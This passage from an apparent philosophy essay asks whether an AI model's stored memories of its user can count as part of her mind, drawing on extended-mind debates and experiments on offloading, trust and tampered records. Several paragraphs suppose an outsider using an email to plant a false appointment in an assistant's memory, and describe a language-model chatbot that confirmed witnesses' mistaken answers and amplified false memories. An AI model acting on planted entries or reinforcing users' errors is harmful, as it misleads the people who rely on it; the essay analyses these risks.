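Across the four experiments, people who received this feedback came to trust a consistently right model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues treat the two models as equally persuasive. Even with feedback, students in the first experiment who had just seen the model fail four times out of four switched to its answer 61% of the time in the fifth conversation, which was about a question they had felt unsure of. They would have switched about 40% of the time by chance.

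The fourth experiment is relevant to Clark's comparison with other people's opinions. Participants trusted AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time, but the experiment did not compare the AI advisers with a clear memory.

These experiments show that people don't need to use an assistant for years before they accept what it tells them. In Jones and colleagues' data, trust was high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. But all three teams made their AI wrong far more often than a good assistant would be. Marcoccia and colleagues tried some of their questions on newer models, including GPT-5.5, which were frequently right on all but the hardest. Someone who has used a mostly accurate assistant for years may have good grounds for trusting it, but counting how often she follows it would not distinguish her from someone who trusts it blindly.

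The experiments also used general questions, but a person usually knows more about her own camera than about a cartoon turtle. She can correct the assistant when it names the wrong model, unless she has forgotten the model, which is when she most needs the record. Everyday life also gives her feedback on some recalled facts. If the assistant has the wrong address for a museum, she will find out when she goes there. If it has wrongly inferred that she likes Nirvana, she gets slightly worse music recommendations and may never find out why. We might expect users to become well calibrated about addresses and appointments but stay poorly calibrated about inferred traits. Testing this would take a study that followed people for months and recorded when they checked what their assistants recalled about them.

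### The careful user's dilemma

These findings give a sensible person reasons to check what an AI tells her. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, conclude that a language model used well therefore fails Clark and Chalmers's test: "it is consulted, not extended". Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A careful user checks what her assistant delivers before she accepts it.
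2. Someone who checks information before accepting it does not endorse it automatically.
3. A resource is part of a person's mind only if she automatically endorses what it delivers.
4. So a careful user's assistant is not part of her mind.

An awkward consequence of requiring automatic endorsement is that the participants who carelessly copied the chatbot's mistakes would have a better claim to an extended mind than those who caught them. Margondai and colleagues prefer to speak of "AI extenders", a notion that does not have this requirement.

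Clark had already found a similar problem about knowledge. Some philosophers hold that a true belief is knowledge only if the believer's own cognitive ability deserves enough of the credit. One of them, Duncan Pritchard, gave Otto credit for noticing that his memory was failing and deliberately adopting the notebook. In *What "Extended Me" Knows*, Clark (2015) replies that he and Chalmers left this awareness out on purpose. People mostly use their memories without attending to them, so the more Otto attends to the notebook as an object, the less it works like memory. Otto then seems unable to have both knowledge and an extended mind.

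A careful user may look up the dose of a medicine but accept the name of her camera without checking. Margondai and colleagues rely on evidence that language models express high confidence whether or not they are right. That is a good reason to check new advice, but a weaker one to check a fact that she told the assistant herself, has seen in its list of memories and has used for a year. She can also read through the list every few weeks and then accept what the assistant recalls from it. Otto does much the same when he takes care over what he writes down. The method works less well for an assistant, because a background process may rewrite an entry the day after she has read it.

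Michaelian (2012), in *Is external memory memory?*, argues that memory in the brain does not meet the condition of automatic endorsement. The brain monitors what it retrieves, using cues such as how detailed a record is, how well it fits with other information and how easily it comes to mind. People then reject many of the records. For example, Inga might seem to remember locking the door today, then decide that the memory is from yesterday. If so, requiring automatic endorsement violates the parity principle, because it holds a notebook to a standard that the brain doesn't meet.

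Michaelian suggests a weaker condition, under which a person decides whether to accept what she retrieves and trusts at least some of it. An assistant with a careful user easily meets this condition, but so might many other things, such as a colleague who is right about half the time. Michaelian himself considers his revised criteria unsatisfactory because they still miss the main difference, which is that the brain constructs representations while a notebook preserves them. He concludes that external memory is not really memory, but adds that this doesn't refute the extended mind thesis, since a notebook could do some other kind of cognitive work.

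**Does checking always rule out automatic endorsement?** Clark answers his own dilemma by arguing that vigilance can be unconscious. He draws on predictive processing, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and estimates how much to trust each source. On a foggy day, for instance, it relies less on vision.

Clark's example is a woman, Temp2, who relies on a broken thermometer. A hidden helper keeps adjusting the room's temperature to match its reading, except on Wednesdays. Temp2 never consciously notices the pattern, but her brain gradually comes to associate the word "Wednesday" on her computer screen with bad readings, and on Wednesdays she fails to take in the thermometer's reading. If the helper changed his day off, her brain would slowly adjust. Clark argues that Otto's brain can assess the notebook in the same way. Otto would then endorse its contents automatically,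 without a deliberate check, but his brain would still be sensitive to signs that the notebook was unreliable.

This also greatly weakens Michaelian's objection, because most of the monitoring he describes needs no deliberate effort either. Inga rarely consults a second source before she trusts her memory of a street. "Automatic" can therefore mean "without a deliberate check", and both the brain and the notebook can meet that condition. Clark accepts that people are often consciously careful with a new device, but says that this care works only "temporarily against" the device becoming part of the mind. A user might test her assistant for a month and then stop thinking about whether to trust it.

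Clark's reply shows that a person can be careful without deliberately checking, but it does not show that users of AI assistants have this kind of care. Temp2 learns because she has a cue, the day of the week, and because her source sometimes fails in ways her brain can register. An assistant's errors often come with no such cue and no failure the user's brain can register. The assistant states a wrong memory in the same fluent prose as a right one, and may leave out the details that people use to judge their own memories. In Jones and colleagues' experiments without feedback, participants trusted the bad model as much as the good one, even though unconscious vigilance had as much chance to work as conscious vigilance. In Shaw and Nave's first study, people who received more wrong answers were not reliably less confident.

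The dilemma does rule out an assistant whose user deliberately checks everything it says, because she is using it as a reference book. But a careful user can accept long-standing facts about herself as she would accept her own memories, while checking new advice and anything that may have changed. Her assistant then meets the condition for those long-standing facts.

### Entries she never accepted

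Past endorsement requires that the person consciously accepted the information at some time and that it was stored because she accepted it. She need not have asked for it to be stored. A woman who mentions that she lives in Portola Valley has consciously accepted that she lives there, and the software stores the fact because she said so. Dash and colleagues found that users had explicitly requested only about 4% of ChatGPT's memory entries. In the same study, GPT-4o rated 77% of entries as stating or paraphrasing what the user had written. If people meant what they typed, roughly three-quarters of the entries could meet the condition. It excludes most of the rest, which the software inferred with varying degrees of support.

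The endorsement condition can also exclude an entry that the user accepted in an earlier form. When a background process rewrites the planned trip to Singapore as a past one, it replaces a plan she endorsed with a report she may never have seen. That report is false if she cancelled the trip without telling the assistant.

Inferred traits are the hardest case. An entry such as "User likes Nirvana" may be true of a user who has never seen it, but that doesn't make it something she believes. Similarly, her medical file may contain her blood type, but if she has never learned it, she has no belief about it. The experiments on wrong answers weaken one possible defence, that she already believes the entry because she would accept it if she saw it. Many of Marcoccia and colleagues' participants accepted what the AI told them about a film, but that is no reason to think they had believed it beforehand.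 A user who reads that she fears failure in career decisions might likewise agree because it sounds plausible and the assistant seems to know her well. Her agreement would show that she believes it from then on, but very little about whether she believed it before.

People also form ordinary beliefs without noticing, though. Clark and Chalmers doubted the condition for this reason, and Michaelian adds support for this doubt by arguing that the brain stores information according to its relevance, whether or not the person has accepted it. Suppose Inga walks past a café every day and registers, without thinking about it, that it has closed. When a friend suggests meeting there, she says that it's shut. She seems to have believed this already, although she had never consciously endorsed it.

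Inga's information about the café is available to the rest of her thinking. It can stop her from suggesting the café, and she will revise it if she sees the lights on. The Nirvana entry, however, affects only what the software produces. The user it describes can't use it when she chooses music for a party, and her own opinion of the band won't correct it unless she happens to tell the assistant. So a trait recorded without her seeing it is not her belief, even if belief doesn't require past endorsement.

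The past-endorsement condition makes more difference to entries that the assistant would readily tell the user. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe information that someone had planted in his notebook, and they give no definite answer. Suppose an outsider uses an email to plant a false appointment in an assistant's memory while the user is asleep. She always consults the assistant about her diary, the entry is easy to retrieve, and she would accept it without checking. If those three conditions are enough, she believes she has the appointment before she wakes up. If past endorsement is also necessary, she comes to believe it only when she reads the entry. Dropping the endorsement condition removes the only one that concerns how an entry got into the store. It also makes cognitive bloat worse, because software can write any number of entries about her. Experimenters have separately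 studied whether people notice planted entries by secretly adding words to lists that people had saved.

Keeping the condition also creates a problem. If it applied to the brain, Inga would not believe that the café had closed, and if it applied only to external stores, it would seem to break the parity principle. A defender could answer that other people can change an assistant's memory, while Inga's information came through her own senses. But friends and advertisers also add to Inga's memory without her noticing.

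The wording is also too strict about timing. A user might find an inferred trait on the settings page, agree with it after some thought and rely on it for years. She has consciously accepted it, but it was stored before she did, so it isn't there because she accepted it. A looser version would require only that she has accepted the entry at some point and that it remains because she chose to keep it. Clark and Chalmers leave room for this in a footnote, which allows a person's history to count as long as present features matter most. Under the looser version, a guess by the software can become her belief only once she has read it and kept it, which excludes any guess that the settings page doesn't show.

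## What experiments show about reliance on external memory

An outsider who plants a false appointment in an assistant's memory relies on the user forgetting her real plans and trusting the record. Psychologists have tested how often people do both, mostly with external stores far simpler than an assistant. An external store is any record outside the brain that a person uses to remember, such as a shopping list. Using one to spare one's own memory is a form of cognitive offloading, which is the use of an action or object outside the head to reduce a task's mental work. Kirsh and Maglio's Tetris players were offloading when they rotated a shape by pressing a key instead of rotating it in their heads.

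### What people remember of what they have saved

The best-known experiments come from a 2011 study led by the psychologist Betsy Sparrow. In one, participants read 40 pieces of trivia, such as the fact that an ostrich's eye is bigger than its brain, and typed each one into a computer. Half believed the computer would save what they typed, and half believed it would erase it. In a later test, those who expected the text to be erased recalled about 30% of the statements, compared with about 20% for those who expected it to be saved. Telling participants to try to remember the statements made no reliable difference.

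Other researchers have had trouble repeating Sparrow's results. The McGill Office for Science and Society's *Digital Amnesia Has Been Exaggerated* describes a 2018 project that repeated 21 social science experiments from *Science* and *Nature*. One of Sparrow's experiments had suggested that hard trivia questions make people think of computers, but the project did not find this effect. Sparrow replied that the team had run the test differently and that some of her original words, such as "Altavista" and "Lycos", were out of date. A German team then took her comments into account and didn't find the effect either.

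That experiment tested what people think of when they don't know an answer. The comparison between saved and erased text also had problems. According to The Hechinger Report, many researchers at a psychology conference said that they had failed to find that people remember saved text less well. In *Saved information is remembered less well than deleted information*, Schooler and Storm (2021) looked for a condition that would explain the mixed results. Their first experiment found the difference only among people who had first gone through a practice round showing that saving worked. Sparrow's trivia experiment had no such round, so it remains unclear why she found the effect. Still, the condition makes sense, because people have little reason to stop remembering things for themselves until they trust the store. Someone who has used an assistant for a year has had a lot of practice.

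Stronger evidence comes from experiments that take a trusted list away. Lu, Kelly and Risko (2020), in *Offloading information to an external store increases false recall*, showed 40 students twenty words at a time, half in red and half in blue. The students copied the two colours onto separate sheets and knew beforehand which sheet they could use in the memory test. They were allowed to use that sheet in the first three rounds. In the fourth, after they had copied all the words, the researchers told them to leave both sheets closed. The students recalled 42% of the words on the sheet they had expected to use and 78% of the words on the other.

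When Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with 40 more students, the students recalled 46% of the list they expected to have at hand and 73% of the other. They tended to write down the words from the other list first, though, which might have interfered with recalling the rest. In a third experiment, 80 students therefore dealt with only one list at a time, and they recalled 48% and 71%. The differences in these experiments ranged from about 1.4 to 1.9 standard deviations, a measure called *d*, and psychologists by convention call 0.8 large. So even if Sparrow's own results don't hold up, people do remember much less of a list that they expect to have at hand.

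Frankel (2025), in *AI may blunt our thinking skills*, quotes Lauren Richmond of Stony Brook University on this loss: "When you've offloaded something, you almost kind of mentally delete it". That is a little too strong, since the students in Lu and colleagues' study still recalled nearly half of what they had offloaded. Most of what they forgot was detail.

### Keeping the gist and losing the words

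Lu and colleagues chose their lists to reveal this. The words in each list were all related to a word missing from it, as "bed", "rest" and "awake" are related to "sleep". In the first experiment, 38% of the students falsely recalled the missing word when they had expected to have the list, compared with 10% when they had not expected it. The figures were 35% and 13% in the repeat, and 40% and 21% in the third experiment.

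Lu and colleagues explain this with a theory that distinguishes verbatim memory traces, which hold the particular words, from gist traces, which hold the general theme. "Sleep" fits the theme, so it easily comes to mind, and a person rejects it only if she remembers enough verbatim detail to notice that it was never there. People who expect to have the list seem to put less effort into the details but still pick up the theme. The other errors fit this account. In the third experiment, students produced 16 other false words related to the theme when they had expected the list, and 3 when they had not. The numbers of unrelated false words were almost the same, at 12 and 11, so the students were not just guessing more freely.

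A person who offloads information can therefore catch an entry that is wildly out of place. If she remembers only that she has a dentist's appointment next week, she will notice if her assistant says she has no dentist, but probably not if it gives the day as Thursday instead of Tuesday. Many mistakes in an assistant's memory are of the second kind, because software that infers or rewrites an entry starts from what the user said and usually stays on the same subject.

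### What saving is good for

Offloading can also help people learn new material, as Benjamin Storm and Sean Stone found in experiments published in 2015. *The Benefits of Saving on New Learning*, a draft of that work, describes an experiment in which 20 students studied pairs of computer files, with ten nouns in each file. For each pair, they studied the first file for 20 seconds, then either saved it for later or closed it without saving before studying the second. They recalled 43% of the second file's words when they had saved the first, and 33% when they had not.

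The Association for Psychological Science's *Saving Old Information Can Boost Memory for New Information* reports that a second study, with 48 other students, found the benefit of saving again, but not when the researchers told students that a saved file might not be there later. The benefit also disappeared when the list in the first file was very short. Both results suggest that saving helps because the student stops keeping the first list in mind, where it would interfere with the second. A student who doubts that she'll see the first list again has to keep it in mind.

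Otto's notebook is made of paper, so it matters whether these effects depend on computers. Flusberg and Ramos (2018), in *Saving-enhanced memory in the real world*, gave 50 students printed lists and had them either save the first list in a folder or shred it. The students then remembered an average of 3.89 of the ten words on the second list after saving and 3.29 after shredding. The effect (*d* = 0.47) was in the same direction as in the 2015 experiments, but smaller than their 0.72 to 0.93. Another replication, *Specifying the mechanisms behind benefits of saving-enhanced memory* (2021), extended the benefit to material learned as movements. In one of its experiments, saving also impaired memory for the saved words. Fellers and Storm (2024), in *The saving enhanced memory effect can be observed when only a subset*, report that people benefit even if they save only some of the items.

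Weaker memory for saved material therefore reflects a division of work between the brain and the store, not simply damage. People gain more than they lose as long as the store is available and correct. Inga might divide the work with her husband in the same way, leaving the birthdays to him. But the division makes people worse at judging whether what they retrieve is right.

### A word that nobody had heard

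In *Offloading memory leaves us vulnerable to memory manipulation*, Risko, Kelly and colleagues (2019) tested whether people notice when somebody tampers with their records. In the first experiment, 72 psychology students listened to about twenty unrelated words, one every four seconds, and typed them into a text file. Their screens then went dark while they counted backwards by sevens for 30 seconds. When the file came back, they wrote the words they had heard on paper and rated their confidence, from 0% to 100%, that each had been in the original list.

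The first three rounds had no interference. During the counting in the fourth, a researcher at another computer secretly added a word to the file, at the top of the list for half of the students and in the middle for the rest. All 72 students wrote the extra word down. Their mean confidence in it was 79% when it was in the middle and 46% when it was at the top, compared with 89% for real words. Some of the difference between the two positions is due to position alone, because mean confidence in a real word at the top of the list was only 70%.

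The researchers then asked increasingly direct questions. When they asked whether anything had stood out in the final list, 86% of the students with a word added in the middle gave no sign of having noticed it, compared with 56% of those with a word added at the top. Finally, the researchers said that they might have added a word and asked which one it was. In the first group 28% identified it, and in the second 53% did. A random guess would be right about 5% of the time, so the students had some information to go on, but nearly half of the second group still chose a genuine word.

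The students' trust in the file was reasonable. By the fourth round, the file had returned more than fifty words without an error, and they had no reason to suspect anyone. They treated it much as Clark and Chalmers say Otto treats his notebook.

### Writing a word down without believing it

The most puzzling answers came from 19 students who reported the extra word as original and then rated the chance that it was original at 0%. Seventeen of them were among the 36 students who had the word at the top of the list.

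Risko and colleagues suggest three reasons, none of which they tested. The students may have used the file to decide what to write but their own memory to decide how confident to be. They may have thought the task was to write down whatever the file contained, and saved their real opinion for the rating. Or they may have written the word because they had nothing to lose by doing so.

The explanations have different consequences for automatic endorsement. If a student was only following what she took to be the instructions, she copied the word without accepting it, like the traveller who starts walking to a gate while doubting the number. But if she rated her own recollection, a zero might mean "I don't remember this", which is compatible with trusting the file. Otto doesn't remember writing most of what is in his notebook, but he believes it. The ratings can't distinguish the two cases. Since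 the question was whether the word had been presented, it is safer to count a zero as a refusal to accept it. The experiment's 100% figure measures only how often students copied the word. If a rating of at least 50% counts as acceptance, 86% of the students accepted a word in the middle of the list and 47% accepted one at the top.

The third experiment avoided the problem by removing the copying. The computer showed 120 students one word at a time while they kept the file in view, and they judged whether each word had definitely, probably, probably not or definitely not been in the original list. They accepted the extra word 77% of the time when it was at the top of the file and 78% when it was in the middle, and most of them chose "definitely". They accepted words from the original list 98% of the time. In a later test without the file, the same students accepted only 4% of words they had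 never seen. An unfamiliar word was about twenty times as likely to be accepted when it was in their own file, though the two tests were not identical.

Response times also gave a small sign that students had registered a difference. Students who accepted both the extra word and a real one in the same position took longer to answer for the extra word. In the middle of the list, they averaged 1.56 seconds for the extra word and 1.09 for the real one. Clark argues that a person can monitor a source without deliberately checking it, and the delay looks like a result of such monitoring. If so, the monitoring didn't stop these students from accepting the word. The analysis was exploratory, and the difference at the top of the list was too small to be reliable.

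### From the file into the head

Risko and colleagues also tested whether the students would come to remember the extra word themselves. In the second experiment, 40 students went through the same four rounds with the extra word always in the middle. After another half-minute of counting, they took a surprise test without the file. They accepted the extra word as part of the last list 60% of the time, nearly as often as real words from that list (66%) and far more often than new words (2.5%). In the third experiment, the students did tell the difference, accepting real words 70% of the time and the extra word just under half the time.

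| Experiment and place of the extra word | Accepted it with the file in view | Picked it out when told a word might be false | Accepted it later without the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: middle | 86% | 28% | not tested |
| 1: top | 47% | 53% | not tested |
| 2: middle | 53% | 28% | 60% |
| 3: middle | 78% | 18% | 45% |
| 3: top | 77% | 27% | 50% |

In the first two experiments, acceptance with the file in view means confidence of at least 50%. The figures for the middle position vary a good deal, partly because each student could encounter only one extra word, so any single percentage is a rough estimate.

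The false memories in the last column are mistakes about where the extra word came from. The students had seen the word a minute or two earlier, and in the second experiment they had written it out by hand. They made a similar mistake with genuine words from the third round, wrongly placing them in the last list 40% of the time in the second experiment and 35% in the third. They made the mistake somewhat more often with the extra word, but the difference was no longer reliable after a correction for the number of comparisons. So part of the effect is ordinary confusion from seeing many words in a short time.

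Even so, the confusion matters in practice when an assistant misleads its user. Suppose she reads a false entry, acts on it, and later finds and deletes it. She may still remember it as something she always knew. In that case, other people who can write to the store have gained some influence over her unaided memory too, and deleting the entry does not undo that.

### What makes people notice

Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2021), in *On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation*, used the same basic procedure to test what would make people more alert. In their first experiment, 32 students accepted the extra word 94% of the time in the fourth round. The researchers then told the students which word had been added to the file and asked whether they had noticed. Only 19% said that they had. When the researchers added another word in a fifth round minutes later, acceptance fell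 only to 72%.

Judging one word after another may encourage people to keep answering "definitely", since nearly every word is genuine. The second experiment therefore asked 160 adults online to type out the words themselves and leave out any they thought had not been in the original list. Among those who learned of the first tampering, the share who included the extra word fell from 78% to 41%. Among those who did not, it fell only from 65% to 58%. Learning of the tampering had no clear effect on how often people included a real word, so it made them better at telling real words from the extra one, not just more suspicious of the whole list.

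The third experiment instead changed what people expected. Before the fourth round, the researchers told half of another 160 adults that they would not have their list in the test. Everyone got the list anyway, with a word added. People who had not expected the list included the extra word 44% of the time, compared with 66% for the others. When told that a word might be false, 75% of those who had not expected the list found it, compared with 54% of the others. They had probably put more effort into remembering the real words, which would fit the results on offloading. Pereira and colleagues point out that the unexpected return of the list might also have made these participants wary.

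Pereira and colleagues explain these results with an existing model of how people decide whether to report a memory. A person judges how likely an item is to be right, using cues such as its familiarity, and compares that likelihood with a threshold she sets according to the situation. If a file has always been right, she can accept an item from it that is barely familiar. News of tampering may raise her threshold, while better learning gives her a clearer sense of which items are familiar. Participants' accounts of their own methods loosely fit this division between the threshold and the sense of familiarity. Those who expected to lose the list said they had relied more on their own memories, but those who learned of the tampering did not say this.

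Trust therefore makes a false entry harder to catch, because a person who trusts her external memory remembers less of what she puts there and accepts each entry with less scrutiny. But an external memory can meet the condition of automatic endorsement only if its owner trusts it. The better it meets that condition, the more its owner depends on other people not to tamper with it.

Being careful can also mean rejecting true entries. In the second experiment, people who caught the extra word in the fourth round had included only 80% of the real words in the first three rounds, while those who missed it had included 93%. The third experiment had a similar gap. Some of those who caught the extra word may simply have rejected a lot of words, including real ones. A user who treated her assistant's memory this way would avoid some errors but also discard facts she had good reason to keep.

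### False memories from chatbots and edited images

Unlike a text file, an assistant converses with its user, and conversation can itself distort memory. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a video of a robbery and then questioned most of them about it, including misleading questions about things that had not happened. One group answered on a form, another answered a chatbot with a fixed script, and a third talked to a chatbot running on a language model, which confirmed their mistaken answers. The third group formed more than three times as many false memories as people who were asked no misleading questions, and 1.7 times as many as people who used the form. A week later, the third group's number of false memories had not gone down.

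Pictures can have a similar effect. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2025), Pataranutaporn and colleagues had 200 people look at photographs and later showed them either the same pictures or versions that AI had altered. Videos that AI had generated from altered photographs had the strongest effect. People who saw these videos reported about twice as many false memories as people who saw the originals again, and were somewhat more confident in those false memories. Many people use the photographs on their phones as an external store, so software that retouches a holiday picture changes a record its owner may later rely on.

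These two experiments show that people can take in false details from a source they have only just encountered, if it agrees with them or shows them a picture. The sources were a chatbot interviewer and the researchers' photographs, whereas Risko and colleagues' students relied on a record they had made themselves. An assistant with memory can also agree with its users or show them pictures, and it has the added advantage of a long record of being right.

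### From a typed list to an assistant

Risko and colleagues tested only students at one Canadian university, but Pereira and colleagues found comparable rates among adults online. The student sample therefore gives less reason to doubt that these findings apply to somebody who has used an assistant for years.

The material is a bigger difference. The student has little reason to care whether "cabbage" was on a list, and nothing else in the student's life bears on it. A false entry about the user's job or family would conflict with many things she knows, so she should catch it more often. An entry about a minor appointment or a half-forgotten preference is more like a word on the list. Risko and colleagues also suspect that people would readily accept a false word that fitted the theme of a list, and false entries about a user are generally plausible in the same way.

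In the experiments, students came across the false word less than a minute after typing the real ones, when their memories were about as good as they would ever be. A user may consult an entry months after the conversation that led to it. Because of this difference, the experiments probably understate how often a false entry would fool her.

On the other hand, the students lost nothing by accepting a false word, and people check more when something is at stake, as Shaw and Nave found when they paid for correct answers. We should expect a patient to double-check a dose that her assistant recalls. But most of what an assistant recalls concerns small matters, which the user has little more reason to check than the students had to check the words.

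The most important difference is that the file was passive. It showed the student everything she had typed, in order, and changed only when a researcher changed it. An assistant selects a few entries, may rewrite them, and works them into fluent advice. A student who remembered hearing two words one after the other could notice a word added between them, but the user of an assistant usually sees no list in which an entry could look out of place.

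Each student had typed the whole list herself, so a word she couldn't remember typing was at least slightly suspicious. A ChatGPT user lacks that clue, because users had asked for very few of the entries in Dash and colleagues' data. If she finds an entry she doesn't remember asking for, the software most likely made it in the normal way, and a planted entry would look the same to her.

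## Part of the mind, a tool it uses, or a second agent

The students who accepted a word that a researcher had slipped into their files were clearly relying on those files, but that doesn't settle whether the files were part of their minds. Rupert, who defends the embedded view, could accept every result of those experiments and still say that the students used an outside tool and trusted it too much.

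An assistant can relate to its user in at least three ways. It can be part of her thinking, support her thinking from outside, or take part as another agent.

Suppose she told her assistant last year which street her dentist is on, has since forgotten, and always relies on what the assistant tells her. Someone changes the record while she is asleep. If this changes one of her beliefs before she wakes, the record is part of her mind.

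Rupert illustrates support from outside the mind with a man who wants to speak to his best friend, the only other living thing in the room. The man doesn't need a detailed mental picture of the room, because he can look for whatever is moving. The room saves him mental work, but few people would call it part of his mind. An assistant that sorts a user's emails with the latest on top helps her in much the same way.

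Delegation is different again, because the user hands over a task, as she might to a secretary, and never thinks about most of the steps. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) describes a user who asks her assistant to book a restaurant table. The assistant asks what food she likes, looks at her calendar, searches the web, checks the options with her and fills in the restaurant's form.

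One assistant could do all of this in a morning, so the answer may differ from one use to the next.

### The pencil and the mathematician

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of inferring that an object is part of a person's thinking from the fact that it is coupled to her, meaning that the two regularly affect each other. They call this the coupling-constitution fallacy. The nerves that make a muscle contract are coupled to it, for example, but are not part of it. The paper opens with a joke in which, on Clark's theory as they present it, a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because somebody coupled it to a mathematician.

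Clark (2006) replies to the joke in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, where he attributes much of the dispute to the two sides misunderstanding each other. His earlier answer to a different critic, in *Memento's Revenge*, also applies to the pencil. He argued there that neither a notebook nor a single neuron is a cognitive system on its own, and that what matters is the notebook's role in the larger system that includes Otto.

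That answer settles the case of the pencil, but it leaves open how to tell a part of the mind from an outside influence. Clark looks at the role information plays. Adams and Aizawa want a "mark of the cognitive", a theory of what makes a process cognitive, though they admit that psychology has no established one. They don't think the skull matters in itself. In an earlier paper, *The bounds of cognition* (2001), they accept the parity principle and point out that some spiders inject enzymes into their prey, so that digestion starts outside the spider's body. They hold that thinking could have spread outside the body too, but that in fact it hasn't.

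A short proposal, *Operationalizing Extended Cognition in Human–AI Systems* (2026), would settle the matter by experiment. It borrows a test called mutual manipulability, under which something is part of a mechanism if changing it changes what the whole does, and changing the whole changes it. Researchers would alter an assistant's memory to see whether the user's reasoning changed, then alter the user's goals to see whether the assistant's output changed. Many assistants would probably pass, but so would two colleagues arguing about a plan. The test might rule out the room in Rupert's example, which doesn't change when the man's goals do, but it can't distinguish a part of somebody's mind from a second agent. The proposal also requires a high degree of integration, and that requirement would have to distinguish the two.

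### Meaning by agreement

Adams and Aizawa's other main objection concerns meaning. The words "53rd Street" in Otto's notebook refer to a street only because English speakers use them that way. Philosophers call such meaning derived. A state of Inga's brain can be a thought about 53rd Street without any such convention, so its meaning is non-derived. Adams and Aizawa hold that any cognitive process must involve some non-derived meaning. Philosophers disagree about where non-derived meaning comes from. One group of theories explains it by causal links between a brain state and the thing it represents.

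Clark looks for a counterexample inside the head. A person can solve a logic problem by picturing two overlapping circles. The overlap stands for shared members only by convention, but the picturing is surely part of her thinking. Adams and Aizawa answer that Clark has confused circles on paper with a mental image of circles. Convention explains what the drawing means. It may also explain why anybody came to have the mental image, just as nobody could picture a car before there were cars, but it doesn't follow that the image gets its meaning from convention.

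They seem to be right about the circles, but Clark has a better reply. He imagines Martians who store pictures of printed words in their heads and read them off later. We would presumably count that store as part of a Martian's memory, even though the printed words get their meaning from convention. If so, it is enough for a record to be properly connected to states that have meaning of their own, and Otto's notebook is connected to such states whenever he reads it.

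This objection applies to an assistant's saved records as much as to Otto's notes, because most of the records are ordinary sentences with derived meaning. The model that selects and interprets them is harder to classify. Adams and Aizawa argue that people can't assign meanings to brain states by agreement, because they can't pick out the states they would need to label. Something similar holds for the numbers inside a language model, since training set most of their values without anyone deciding what each should stand for. *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence* (Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, 2025) nevertheless classes such systems as having only derived meaning, because everything they learned from was the product of human purposes.

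The objection applies to the whole assistant if Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo are right. If they are wrong, the objection is much weaker, but the extended view has another problem, because a system with meaning of its own begins to look like a second thinker rather than an extra piece of the user's memory.

### Cheaper explanations and the structure of memory

Rupert relies on a principle of conservatism. If two theories explain the same findings, we should prefer the one that requires less revision of what we already accept. The embedded view can explain how Otto gets to the museum without locating any of his beliefs in his notebook. Even if we can't understand his behaviour without the notebook, it doesn't follow that the notebook is part of his mind. As Rupert points out, we can't fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy in the 1920s, but the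 economy was not part of the invasion.

Clark and Chalmers had claimed that a wider notion of belief would be more unified and more useful in explanation, which could justify the revision. Rupert tests this claim against the psychology of memory. In one standard experiment, people learn which man is married to which woman. The experimenter then announces that the couples have all divorced and remarried, and people learn the new pairs more slowly than the old ones because the old pairs interfere. A person who writes both lists in a notepad has no such trouble. People also remember a pair such as "cow" and "ball" better if they make up their own sentence linking the words than if they read someone else's. Who made up the sentence should make no difference to people who have the notepad open in front of them. "Notepads do not generate associations," Rupert writes, "at least not by themselves."

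Clark accepts these differences but denies that they matter. He compares the notebook to a text that someone has learned by heart, perhaps in a language she doesn't understand. She may have to recite five lines to reach the sixth, which is unlike most remembering, but we still count it as memory. He adds that many scientists once pictured human memory as a store of fixed text, and nobody took this to mean that people don't think.

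This is a good defence of calling Otto's entry a belief, but a weaker answer to Rupert's point about science, because a category that covers both brain memory and notepads predicts very little about either. In the offloading experiments, for example, Lu and colleagues explained their results by how much effort students put into remembering a list they expected to have at hand. That explanation works equally well whether or not the sheet of paper was part of a student's mind.

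An assistant is closer to human memory than a notepad is. It generates associations, and its summaries keep the gist but lose details. Outdated records also seem to mislead it in *Fortunate Recall*, a problem loosely like the one people have with the remarried couples. Adams and Aizawa's list of differences is also out of date. They argued that brains process information differently from phones and computers because only brains could process language and recognise faces. Devices now do both. But two systems can do the same task in different ways, and nobody has shown that assistants forget or mix things up according to the same laws as people. So Rupert's objection is weaker against an assistant than against a notepad, but it isn't defeated.

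His other argument has become stronger. Anyone with a telephone can call directory enquiries, will do so when she needs a number, and will accept whatever number the operator gives. Without the condition of past endorsement, she would count as already believing every number in the directory, which is absurd. Requiring past endorsement avoids this, but conscious endorsement happens inside the head, so the inside has a special status after all. It then seems more natural to say that a person uses the notebook than that it is part of her mind.

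In 2004, Rupert considered a compromise, suggested by William Lycan, under which the person need only have caused the record to exist. He replied that she could create an enormous database with one keystroke. A user now does something very similar when she copies a profile from one assistant and pastes it into another, and she may not have read any of it.

### How far the mind would spread

In *The Narrow Mind*, Gertler accepts that Otto's notebook has the same status as the beliefs stored in his brain, and concludes that neither is part of his mind in the strict sense. Only occurrent states are, such as what he is thinking or feeling now. She takes this position, which Clark and Chalmers call extreme, because she thinks that counting both as part of the mind would extend it too far.

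In one of Gertler's cases, Elsa wants to be rid of some unpleasant beliefs and hands control of her thoughts to a demon she wrongly takes to be virtuous. The demon is always there, his messages reach her without effort on her part, she can't help accepting them, and she agreed to the arrangement in advance. Gertler concludes that the four conditions make the demon part of Elsa's mind, although he is the sort of thing she would fear as an outside force.

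The argument is weak where it treats Elsa's advance agreement as past endorsement. Past endorsement requires that a person accepted the information, and Elsa only accepted the demon. Turning on an assistant's memory gives a similar blanket permission, which isn't the same as accepting whatever the software later writes. A defender of extended cognition who keeps the past-endorsement condition can therefore exclude both the demon and any entries the user has never seen, but one who drops it can't exclude them on these grounds.

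Gertler also imagines that Otto has a twin, Ingo, who shares the notebook. They trust each other's entries and can't tell who wrote which, so a single entry is a belief of both men, and Otto has no better access to it than Ingo does. Clark doesn't find this troubling. He argues that a person's stored memories would still be their own even if science let someone else look into them. That seems tolerable for twins, but Gabriel and colleagues expect families and small businesses to share assistants, and by the same reasoning everyone who relied on a shared record would share the beliefs in it.

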